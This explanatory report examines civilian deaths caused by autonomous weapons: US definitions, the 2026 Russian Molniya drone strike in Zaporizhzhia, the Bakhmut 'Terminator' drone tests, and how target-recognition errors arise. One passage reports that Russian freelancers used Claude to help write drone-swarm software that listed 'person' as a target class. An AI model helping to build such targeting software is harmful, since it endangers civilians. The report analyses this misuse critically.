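# Unintended civilian deaths from autonomous weapons outside human control

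## What did Michèle Flournoy warn of, and what is a "rogue" weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some defend ships against incoming missiles, and others fly over a battlefield searching for tanks. Because no person approves each attack, a software error can kill people nobody meant to harm. Governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how serious that danger is and how to prevent it.

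Michèle Flournoy, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy, warned in *AI Is Already at War* that AI models without proper safeguards could do many kinds of unintended harm, and that "rogue systems" might even kill American soldiers, or unarmed civilians in or near a combat zone. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in October 2023, and she later filed it as a statement to the US Senate. The warning comes near the end of the essay, which covers military uses of AI broadly, from aircraft maintenance to intelligence analysis.

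Most of Flournoy's essay argues that the Pentagon should "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI. She thinks nobody can halt AI progress in the United States, because the mathematics is available everywhere, the skills have spread, and curiosity and profit keep the work going. She also thinks trying to halt it would be a mistake, because China is building the same military tools and might then fight at a tempo that US forces could not match. She recommends hiring more technical staff, buying software more quickly, and letting officials move money from failing programmes to promising ones.

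Flournoy lists several dangers. A model can misidentify people or objects as targets. A "black box" model, one whose reasoning nobody can adequately explain, can lead military planners into hazardous decisions. She considers this risk most acute when a force takes software built for one situation and uses it in another without enough testing. However careful the United States is, an adversary could also corrupt the data its systems depend on, or spoof a computer-vision tool so that it targets a civilian vehicle instead of a military one. Only some of these dangers involve autonomous weapons. A black-box model that advises planners is a decision-support system, which can cause deaths only if people act on its advice. Flournoy discusses both kinds of system without distinguishing them.

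Most of Flournoy's safeguards would help the Pentagon understand the AI it buys. She wants vendors to disclose where their training data came from. She also wants the department to test more, spend more on AI safety and security research, and insist that users and developers can explain how a model behaves. She defends these measures on practical grounds, predicting that the first time an AI application causes serious unintended harm on the battlefield, soldiers will probably not trust it and lawmakers will probably suspend or ban it. Safety work therefore protects adoption in the long run, even if it slows adoption at first, and she calls the tension between safety and adoption a conundrum. Her prediction is plausible, but she offers no precedent for it. She also doesn't cite a case in which a rogue system killed anyone, or estimate how often one might.

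Flournoy discloses ties to two companies that would gain from faster buying. She had advised Shield AI, which designed a small drone that flies itself through buildings and sends back video. When she wrote the essay, she was advising Rhombus Power, whose software helps US Strategic Command warn of movements of nuclear-armed missiles. Foreign Affairs noted that she was also a co-founder and managing partner of the consultancy WestExec Advisors. These ties are a reason to read her case for speed with some care, but less of a reason to discount her warning, which does little to promote the industry's products.

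### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since the Department of Defense first issued its policy in 2012. Under the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 revision changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", but the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

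A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon sent to destroy any tank of a given model therefore counts as autonomous, because it selects its own targets, even though a person chose the model.

In a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave examples of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Phalanx, a huge Gatling gun on warships, becomes autonomous when too many missiles are approaching and an operator switches on an algorithm that picks them out and fires at them. A radar-seeking missile is semi-autonomous because a pilot decides that a particular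 enemy radar is a legitimate target before launching it. The missile then flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects the radar and destroys it. A newer kind of munition carries an image classifier, a program trained to recognise, say, Russian tanks. It flies to an area, checks images until the classifier finds a match, and attacks. This weapon is also autonomous, because nobody picked that particular tank.

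Horowitz pointed out that nobody supervises the semi-autonomous missile after launch, and that the radar might turn out to be on top of a school. The missile is therefore under no closer control in flight than an autonomous one. The line between the two categories depends on who chose the target. Whether anyone can still intervene is a separate question, but it may matter more to the people near the target.

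A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, as the pilot who launches the radar-seeking missile does. A person *on the loop* watches the weapon and can stop it, as a sailor can by switching off the Phalanx. In the directive, a weapon with this second kind of oversight is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, meaning that operators can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Once the tank-hunting munition in Horowitz's example is in the air, nobody is in or on the loop, because nobody can recall it.

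*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, before the 2023 revision, explained that the directive did not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief, and that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy at all. The directive does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" has since entered US doctrine, but only as a description of current systems. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that new targeting guidance uses the phrase this way and foresees other systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which would put humans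 "on the loop" instead. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The second claim can be true only if the algorithm in the Phalanx, which can select and strike targets autonomously, does not count as AI.

### How old these weapons are, and why people disagree

Autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, are decades old. Horowitz estimated that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Israeli Harpy as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate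 (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn trace the history back further, to a light-chasing "electric dog" that John Hays Hammond Jr. built in 1916 as a model for self-guiding torpedoes. They continue through the bombsights of the Second World War to the bombs used in Vietnam, which steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen.

Yet Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says the weapons now in use are not "fully autonomous", since humans remain involved at some point between finding a target and destroying it. Both accounts can be right, because a weapon like the Phalanx selects its own targets after a sailor switches it on.

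Other definitions are much stricter. In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* says this standard comes close to requiring a self-aware machine. Commentators often describe the Harpy as fully autonomous because it can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for radar emissions, and attack the source without supervision. An analysis from CEPA disputes the label, because a human presets the area and the radio frequencies and the weapon cannot learn or change its rules. Those presets make no difference under the Pentagon's test, because "any radar on these frequencies, in this area" describes a class of targets.

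Experts also disagree over whether software alone can be a weapon. In July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should cover the programs that fuse sensor data, assign targets and direct the strike, as well as the drone or missile. Horowitz and Kahn hold that systems that recommend targets to commanders are not weapons, because people then decide whether to attack. The two positions are closer than they look, since Bondar and Mande are chiefly worried about software that will soon make that decision without an operator.

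Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Negotiators in Geneva began work about a decade ago and have only recently agreed on how to characterise them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts much of the blame on the phrase "meaningful human control", particularly the word "meaningful". States use the phrase to try to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September (Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a modest revision.

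Horowitz and Kahn propose asking how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in choosing and attacking targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. This is probably the better approach for studying civilian deaths. A munition that may search a town for anything resembling a military truck has far more discretion, and far more civilians around it, than a gun that fires at missiles closing on a warship.

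### Four meanings of "rogue"

Flournoy does not define "rogue". People use the word for failures that have little in common except that a weapon uses force in a way its commanders did not intend.

The simplest of these is error. A classifier labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, and the weapon attacks the truck, as it was designed to attack missile launchers. This can happen without any part breaking, and the weapon is still operating within its orders. The cause may be a coding mistake, a faulty sensor, or a setting unlike any in which the developers tested the software.

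An enemy can also cause the error on purpose, as in Flournoy's example of the spoofed vision system and the civilian vehicle. A weapon may do very well in tests under ordinary conditions and still fail badly against an opponent who has searched its software for weak points.

In other cases nobody can reach the weapon, because the enemy has jammed its radio link or it never had one. Its software may be working perfectly, but no one can call off the attack if circumstances change after launch, for example if a bus stops beside the target tank or a ceasefire begins. Militaries sometimes choose weapons that can attack without a link. Horowitz described Ukrainian attack drones that continue on their own if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Engineers adopted this design because Russian jamming kept defeating drones that needed a pilot all the way. Such a weapon should be called rogue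 only when it makes an attack that its commander would have stopped.

Another meaning of "rogue", familiar from films, is a weapon that identifies its targets correctly and remains within its operators' reach, but pursues a goal they did not give it. The Pentagon's glossary lists many causes of "failure", including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. It does not list a weapon having its own goal, although the wording leaves room for causes it does not name. The policy comes closest in its testing rules, which call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Horowitz and Kahn regard the safety of the most advanced AI models as an entirely different problem from autonomous weapons.

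Flournoy's examples of targeting gone wrong all involve error or enemy interference. She does not describe a weapon that acts against its orders, so by "rogue systems" she most likely means systems affected by error or interference.

The ambiguity can confuse a discussion even between well-informed people. When Schneider raised the prospect of a "rogue drone swarm", Horowitz answered that he was not very worried about it, at least for the United States. He reasoned that militaries are conservative about weapons, that an accountable person would have to activate the swarm, and that commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have a strong incentive to make sure it works. He was more concerned that senior leaders would trust AI advice too much. But he was describing a "super unreliable" swarm, which is "rogue" in the sense of error, and his reasons fit that sense best. Caution in buying weapons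 gives less protection against an enemy who finds a flaw after the weapon is in service. Accountability establishes whom to blame and may make people careful beforehand, but it cannot stop a swarm that is already in the air.

### Which deaths are unintended

The Pentagon instead uses the term *unintended engagement* for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes attacks on the intended target that do more harm to bystanders than the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) and the commander's intent allow. The term covers harm to both friendly troops and civilians, the two groups in Flournoy's warning, and it applies whatever the cause.

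It does not cover every civilian killed by an autonomous weapon. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks aimed at civilians. But a commander may strike a military target expecting that some bystanders will be killed, provided that the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

If the tank-hunting munition's classifier mistakes a bus for a tank and the passengers die, that is an unintended engagement. In another case, the commander might expect a strike on a real tank beside a house to kill residents, judge those deaths lawful and accept them. A flawless weapon would cause those deaths too. If someone loads the munition with images of civilian cars and sends it over a city, the deaths result from a criminal order, and the weapon has not gone rogue in any sense.

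These categories are hard to separate when a force knows how often its weapon errs. The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the Pentagon says this does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk by never attacking. If a commander releases a hundred munitions, knowing from tests that about one in a hundred will pick a wrong target, the commander can expect about one wrong attack without intending any. Under the Pentagon's definition, that attack is still unintended, although the commander accepted the risk in advance. An investigator who later finds a burnt-out bus would need the test results, the targeting data and the orders to tell whether the attack was a surprise, an accepted risk or a crime.

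## Have AI-guided weapons already killed civilians?

AI-guided weapons have probably killed civilians at least once. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about a dozen kilometres from the front line, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators studied wreckage and software from drones of the same kind and concluded that no person had picked the final target. It is harder to establish whether anyone meant to kill the people at the gas station, because investigators can learn from wreckage how a drone worked but not what orders its operators had.

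The term "AI-guided" also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly drones that use machine vision to lock onto a target in the last moments of an attack, after an operator has chosen it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike, this was until recently the only way either side used machine vision on a large scale. The strike drew attention because the software seems to have chosen the target as well.

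### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a small model aeroplane. Russia launched these drones at the city in waves, and this one flew in a group of about six.

Ukrainian investigators believe the system works in stages. Before launch, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. The drone carries stored images of the terrain, which it can use to stay on course without a pilot. As it gets close, software on a small onboard computer looks for objects it has been trained to recognise and steers the drone towards one. At the gas station, that object was probably a propane tank.

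Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes how the drone, before it could reach a tank, hit the wall of an apartment building in its path and exploded near people sheltering underneath. The Insider named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The two men died later of their injuries, according to *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си при удар* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

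Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. This claim is narrower than some of the headlines. It covers only Russian drones, and *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports it as conditional on the findings being confirmed.

Whether the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what its software could select as a target. If the operators chose the gas station and the software only decided which part of it to hit, the drone was semi-autonomous, much like a missile that picks its own aim point on a ship someone has selected. If it would have dived at any propane tank it detected, even one away from the station, it was choosing its own targets and was therefore autonomous. Meduza's wording fits either reading, since it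 calls the gas station a "specific target" and the tanks the "final target". The Insider's wording fits the second better, since it says operators sent the drone towards the station and it then selected a target independently.

### How strong the evidence is

The drones had video cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them, and Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of the aircraft in the group emitted radio traffic. A pilot therefore probably wasn't flying the drone by radio, but this doesn't establish that software chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita pointed out, a drone without antennas could be following a preprogrammed route, and a drone sent to fixed coordinates doesn't select its own target.

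Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are popular for robotics and computer vision. Nvidia confirmed from the New York Times's photographs that the modules were its own. It said it does not sell them in Russia but that resellers offer them widely. Bondar considered the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. On its own, though, the module is evidence only of what the drone could have done, because a computer that can process video may be there only to help with navigation or to track a target that a person has already picked. Ukrainian military intelligence reported on 12 August that it had found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom.

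The most persuasive evidence comes from the contents of the modules, which Ukrainian experts could read because they were unencrypted. The modules held terrain images and code, and the experts said the code listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to a set of coordinates would not need such a list. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

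It is less clear how much of this evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware reported that investigators had modules from both this attack and intact test drones, whereas The Insider wrote about computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. New York Times reporters saw and photographed two drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza noted that the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians does not appear in their article. The two intact drones came down in the same attack according to Meduza, but in earlier attacks according to Rzeczpospolita.

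These gaps weaken the finding but probably don't overturn it. Ukraine had recovered similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before 6 July. If several drones of one type fly together in radio silence, and the ones that survive intact contain target-recognition code, the one that exploded most likely contained it too. The Ukrainian officials who supplied the findings have an interest in how the world sees Russian attacks. The interpretation of the code depends on their word, but Nvidia's identification of the hardware doesn't.

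There is good evidence that Russia has flown drones able to select their own targets at Zaporizhzhia, and fairly good evidence that one of them killed these three people. The least certain part is whether the drone was targeting a propane tank. Investigators inferred this from the list of target classes and from the gas station's position on the drone's path, but a drone that hits a wall on the way leaves little evidence of what its software had selected, if it had selected anything yet. Some later writing presents the inference as fact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, says that operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, while the August reports said only that investigators believed this.

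### In what sense the deaths were unintended

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." But if the Ukrainian account is right, the operators also selected a place, a city gas station where people work and drivers stop.

Some evidence suggests that Russian forces choose such places deliberately. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, the targets in the Zaporizhzhia tests included gas stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. In September 2026, drones struck three gas stations in Kyiv within two days. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Dezvoltatorii ruși au folosit inteligența artificială pentru a construi software pentru drone* that two of these attacks killed at least two people and wounded 12. All three stations belonged to the state oil and gas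 company Ukrnafta and were on a list of 18 expected targets that had been circulating on Telegram. The September attacks in Kyiv can't establish what the Molniya's operator was thinking in July, but they make it harder to believe that the drone was heading for a gas station by mistake.

A gas station is normally a civilian object, so attacking it is unlawful unless it contributes to military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles. Even then, the attacker must weigh the likely civilian deaths. Whoever programmed the route made these judgments, or failed to make them, before the software had any part in the attack.

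The software's task was to find an object at the station, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it mistook a person, a car or a building for a propane tank. A more accurate recognition system would not have protected anyone there. The attack might have been worse if everything had worked, because the drone would have exploded against a tank of flammable gas at a place open to the public.

The failure was in the flying. The drone hit an apartment building in its path and killed people who were sheltering beneath the wall it struck. A pilot watching the video might have flown over the building, so the lack of a human at the controls may have contributed to these deaths. But pilots also misjudge obstacles, and a drone following a simple preset route, with no ability to recognise targets, could have hit the same wall.

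Under the Pentagon's definition this looks like an unintended engagement, since the operators presumably did not mean to hit the building. That label is accurate but rather misleading. If an artillery shell aimed at a gas station fell short and killed people, few would say that the shell had gone rogue or that its crew was blameless. If the drone's operators were willing to kill whoever was at the station, its failure changed which civilians died, and perhaps how many, but the attack endangered civilians either way.

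The strike is therefore weak support for Flournoy's warning about mistaken recognition. It is better evidence that autonomy can help a force carry out attacks that are reckless or criminal to begin with, a danger she did not dwell on. Defenders have no radio link to jam on such a drone, so it can reach a city that a remotely piloted drone might not.

### Earlier claims from Libya and Bakhmut

The best-known claim that an autonomous drone killed someone concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter used in Libya in 2020. In 2021, a UN panel of experts raised the possibility that it had operated autonomously there. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Главком, points out that the UN report only suggested such use and that no death was confirmed. A drone that can attack by itself may still have had a pilot that day, and even an autonomous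 attack may have killed nobody. The case is often cited as the first time a machine killed someone on its own, but it can't serve as a precedent for civilian deaths.

Ukrainian drones with AI were reportedly finding and striking targets without human help by 2023. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, those reports described strikes on vehicles rather than infantry and mentioned no deaths.

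A more specific claim came in June 2026 from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist at a press event that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He said the drones flew three to five kilometres to the front in around ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which AI searched a set area and attacked whatever it found. Operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

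Nobody filmed the attack. The unit inspected the area afterwards with piloted drones and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck." HuffPost Greece reported that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not supervise the test. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers confirmation unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy said that the test was a single event and that the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had kept the technology out of wider use. He had a commercial reason to advertise his drones' abilities, although it would be unusual to do so by admitting to a test that seems to conflict with government policy.

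The physical evidence for Bakhmut is much thinner than for Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine could take apart unexploded Russian drones and read their memory, but for Bakhmut there is only a drone maker's second-hand account of what people inferred from the scene. According to Small Wars Journal, a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators will struggle to check whether an attack was lawful. This problem applies to both cases, and it could make a wrongly killed civilian very hard to distinguish from a soldier killed as intended, particularly in territory the attacker does not control.

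Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is entirely accurate, the drones near Bakhmut apparently killed the Russian soldiers their unit wanted to kill, so the deaths are not an example of a weapon going rogue. The danger to civilians came from the order to attack everything found in the area. Such an order does not require the software to make fine distinctions, so the main protection for a farmer or a medic is the commander's judgement about whether any such person is there. УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, drawing on a report by Ars Technica, notes that such a mission needs careful planning and risks hitting friendly troops or civilians. Near Bakhmut in 2024, after long fighting, a commander may have had good grounds to think that only soldiers remained in a small strip of the front, but the same order would be far more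 dangerous in an inhabited town.

Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment that took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and takes great care to avoid civilian casualties.

### Tests in 2026 and a private Russian project

Russia and Ukraine were both testing autonomous target selection by the summer of 2026. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing it around Zaporizhzhia since May, on the Molniya and V2U drones. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine has been running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests. This is only modest reassurance, because the Bakhmut test was not publicly known for about two years.

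Fedorov argues that Ukraine can't wait for rules. In an October interview with The Washington Post, which the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre carried as *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, he said his greatest worry was that Russia and its allies would be first to build fully autonomous drones with no communication links. He wants Ukraine to build them first, gain the advantage and then set the terms of regulation. This is understandable from a country fighting for its survival. But if Ukrainian investigators are right about the Molniya, Russia had already flown the kind of drone he feared, and building the drones before regulating them means testing them during a war, sometimes near civilians.

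Developers outside armies are also working on such software. In September, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a small group of Russian developers used Claude to help write software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. According to The Insider (2026), Anthropic found that the software could select targets and order a detonation without human involvement, and that "person" was one of its target classes.

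That class makes the project more worrying for civilians than a drone trained to find fuel tanks or trucks. The law separates soldiers from civilians mostly by their role and what they are doing, which a camera may not capture. The developers trained their software to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian equipment on the friendly side, but The Insider's account mentions no category for people who are neither. The area the developers had in mind for missions included cities near the front, where many of the people in view would be residents.

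Anthropic judged the developers to be a specialised freelance team that took both civilian and military contracts. Of the nine accounts it linked to them, eight had been used only for work unrelated to weapons. Members appeared to have ties to a regional university and to a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and from the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds military research, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic blocked the accounts. The Insider does not connect the team with the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

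It is unclear whether anyone tested the software outside a simulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*, and there is no known use of it in combat. Software that can label a person as a target in a simulator may perform badly over a real street, and a developer's claims don't show how reliable it is. Still, a few contractors with rented computers and a commercial AI model made enough progress to worry the company whose model they were using. A government that wanted to keep such weapons away from populated areas would have to watch small teams like this one as well as its own arms makers.

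## How can a weapon's software mistake a civilian for a target?

Recognition software compares patterns in an image with patterns it learned from earlier images. A wrong match can endanger a civilian, but so can a correct one, because civilians and their vehicles often look like the people and vehicles a force wants to attack.

### From image to target

A sensor, usually a video camera or a thermal imager, first produces a grid of pixels recording brightness, colour or heat. From high up, a person may cover only a few dozen pixels. If a shovel and a rifle look the same at that size, no later step can reliably tell them apart.

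A program called a detector then searches the grid for regions likely to contain an object and draws a box around each one. Most modern detectors are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers give the network images that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. For each box, the trained network calculates a score for every target class it has learned, such as "tank", "truck" or "person", and assigns the class with the highest score.

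That highest score is the confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. If the software is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the objects that score 0.9 have the right label. The basic process doesn't guarantee this calibration, so it isn't always safe to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the label is correct, as people tend to do.

In the last step, the software compares an object's score with a threshold and treats the object as a target if the score is higher. A farm truck that scores 0.62 for "military truck" becomes a target if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold lets the weapon find more real targets, including some half hidden under trees, but also produces more false positives. Raising it has the opposite effect. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some farm trucks will always score higher than some military trucks. The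 choice of threshold depends on which error seems worse, and a commander worried about an approaching column may judge that differently from a family living beside the road.

Older air-defence weapons such as the Patriot follow explicit rules written by programmers, so engineers can trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Patriot batteries still shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but the explicit rules made those errors easier to explain afterwards. Programmers don't write the rules inside a neural network, so it is hard to predict which objects it will mislabel.

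Software for video repeats the whole process on every frame, which caused early problems for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by searching drone footage for objects. Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, but its history provides some of the best public evidence about military recognition software. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, described its first use in Somalia in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Because the algorithms assessed each frame separately, labels flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The software also flagged so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. Operators later found it more useful, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.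 Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026).

A small chance of error in each frame adds up over many frames. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a civilian stays in view for ten seconds, the software classifies that person 300 times. If each classification had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the software would have about a 95% chance of wrongly flagging the person as a target at least once. Developers can prevent most of these errors by requiring the same result in many frames before the weapon acts. But real errors are not independent. A man carrying a long pipe looks much the same in every frame, so software that mislabels him once will probably keep doing so.

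### Why a low error rate may not be low enough

Suppose a weapon's camera passes over 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants and 9,900 are civilians. The software flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It therefore flags 95 combatants and 99 civilians, so just over half of the people it flags are civilians, even though it classifies almost 99% of the 10,000 people correctly.

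When civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1, software that wrongly flags a small percentage of civilians can flag more civilians than combatants, even if it correctly flags nearly all the combatants. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the civilians in a group of 9,900 civilians and 100 combatants, it would flag about 10 civilians, and they would make up about 9% of those flagged.

The general formula needs three numbers. Let *p* be the share of people in view who are combatants, *s* the share of combatants the software flags, and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags. Then:

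civilian share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies the formula to several invented cases, each with 10,000 people in view.

| Combatants in view | Combatants the software finds | Civilians it wrongly flags | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 9% |
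| 100 | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | about 10 | 12% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

Finding more combatants barely lowers the share of civilians among those flagged. If the software in the first row found all 100 combatants instead of 95, civilians would still be almost half of those flagged. Reducing false positives lowers that share a great deal, but if developers do it by raising the threshold, the software will miss more combatants, as in the third row. They need better software or better images to reduce false positives without missing more combatants.

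The last two rows are for the same software as the first. Only the surroundings differ, and the civilian share changes from 91% to 1%. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon can therefore affect civilians' safety more than the engineers who built it. When a test report gives an error rate, the commander also needs to know the setting in which it was measured.

Some US planners reason this way about war at sea. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson recounts the argument that US forces could accept less accurate software there, because commercial ships and small civilian boats would have had time to leave the war zone and any vessels that remained would be hostile. This amounts to claiming that *p* is close to 1, which is reasonable if the boats have left. But the crew of a fishing boat that never heard the warning would have little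 protection, because the planners are willing to use software that can detect a vessel without identifying it.

The calculation leaves out that a small drone carries one warhead and attacks one target, so not everyone it flags is killed. If it picks the object with the highest score, and the scores are reliable, it may do better than the averages in the table. An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. A 1% error rate across all civilians could mean almost no errors for children and a rate many times higher for men carrying tools. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a hypothetical example in Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. Software that learned to recognise friendly forces from American data might associate them with being tall, and then label short people as enemies.

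### When conditions differ from the training images

An error rate measured in one place may not hold in another, because the conditions of use may differ from the training conditions. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

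The confidence score often doesn't show that an object belongs to none of the classes the software has learned. In many classifiers, the scores for all the classes must add up to one. If the software has learned only "tank", "truck" and "missile launcher", and the camera passes over a combine harvester, the software still divides the full score among those three classes. One class may get most of the score because the harvester resembles the other two even less.

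In a US Air Force test made public in 2021, an experimental targeting program was far less accurate than its confidence scores implied. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Raising the confidence threshold does little to prevent this kind of failure, because the wrong answers get high scores too.

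Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not establish which change caused the failure. The test involved a single experimental program, and his figures were rough. It shows that a program's confidence and accuracy can differ greatly, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

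The obvious remedy is to collect more varied images, but this is harder for armies than for carmakers. A company developing self-driving cars can film pedestrians from every angle in all weathers, but few people can film Chinese or Russian missiles this way. Developers increasingly use synthetic images, generated from real ones, to fill in missing angles and backgrounds. Software trained on them may still fail if the synthetic images differ from real ones in ways nobody noticed.

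Maven's accuracy dropped under several distribution shifts in real operations. Manson told The Wire China that the programme's algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and struggled with objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms.

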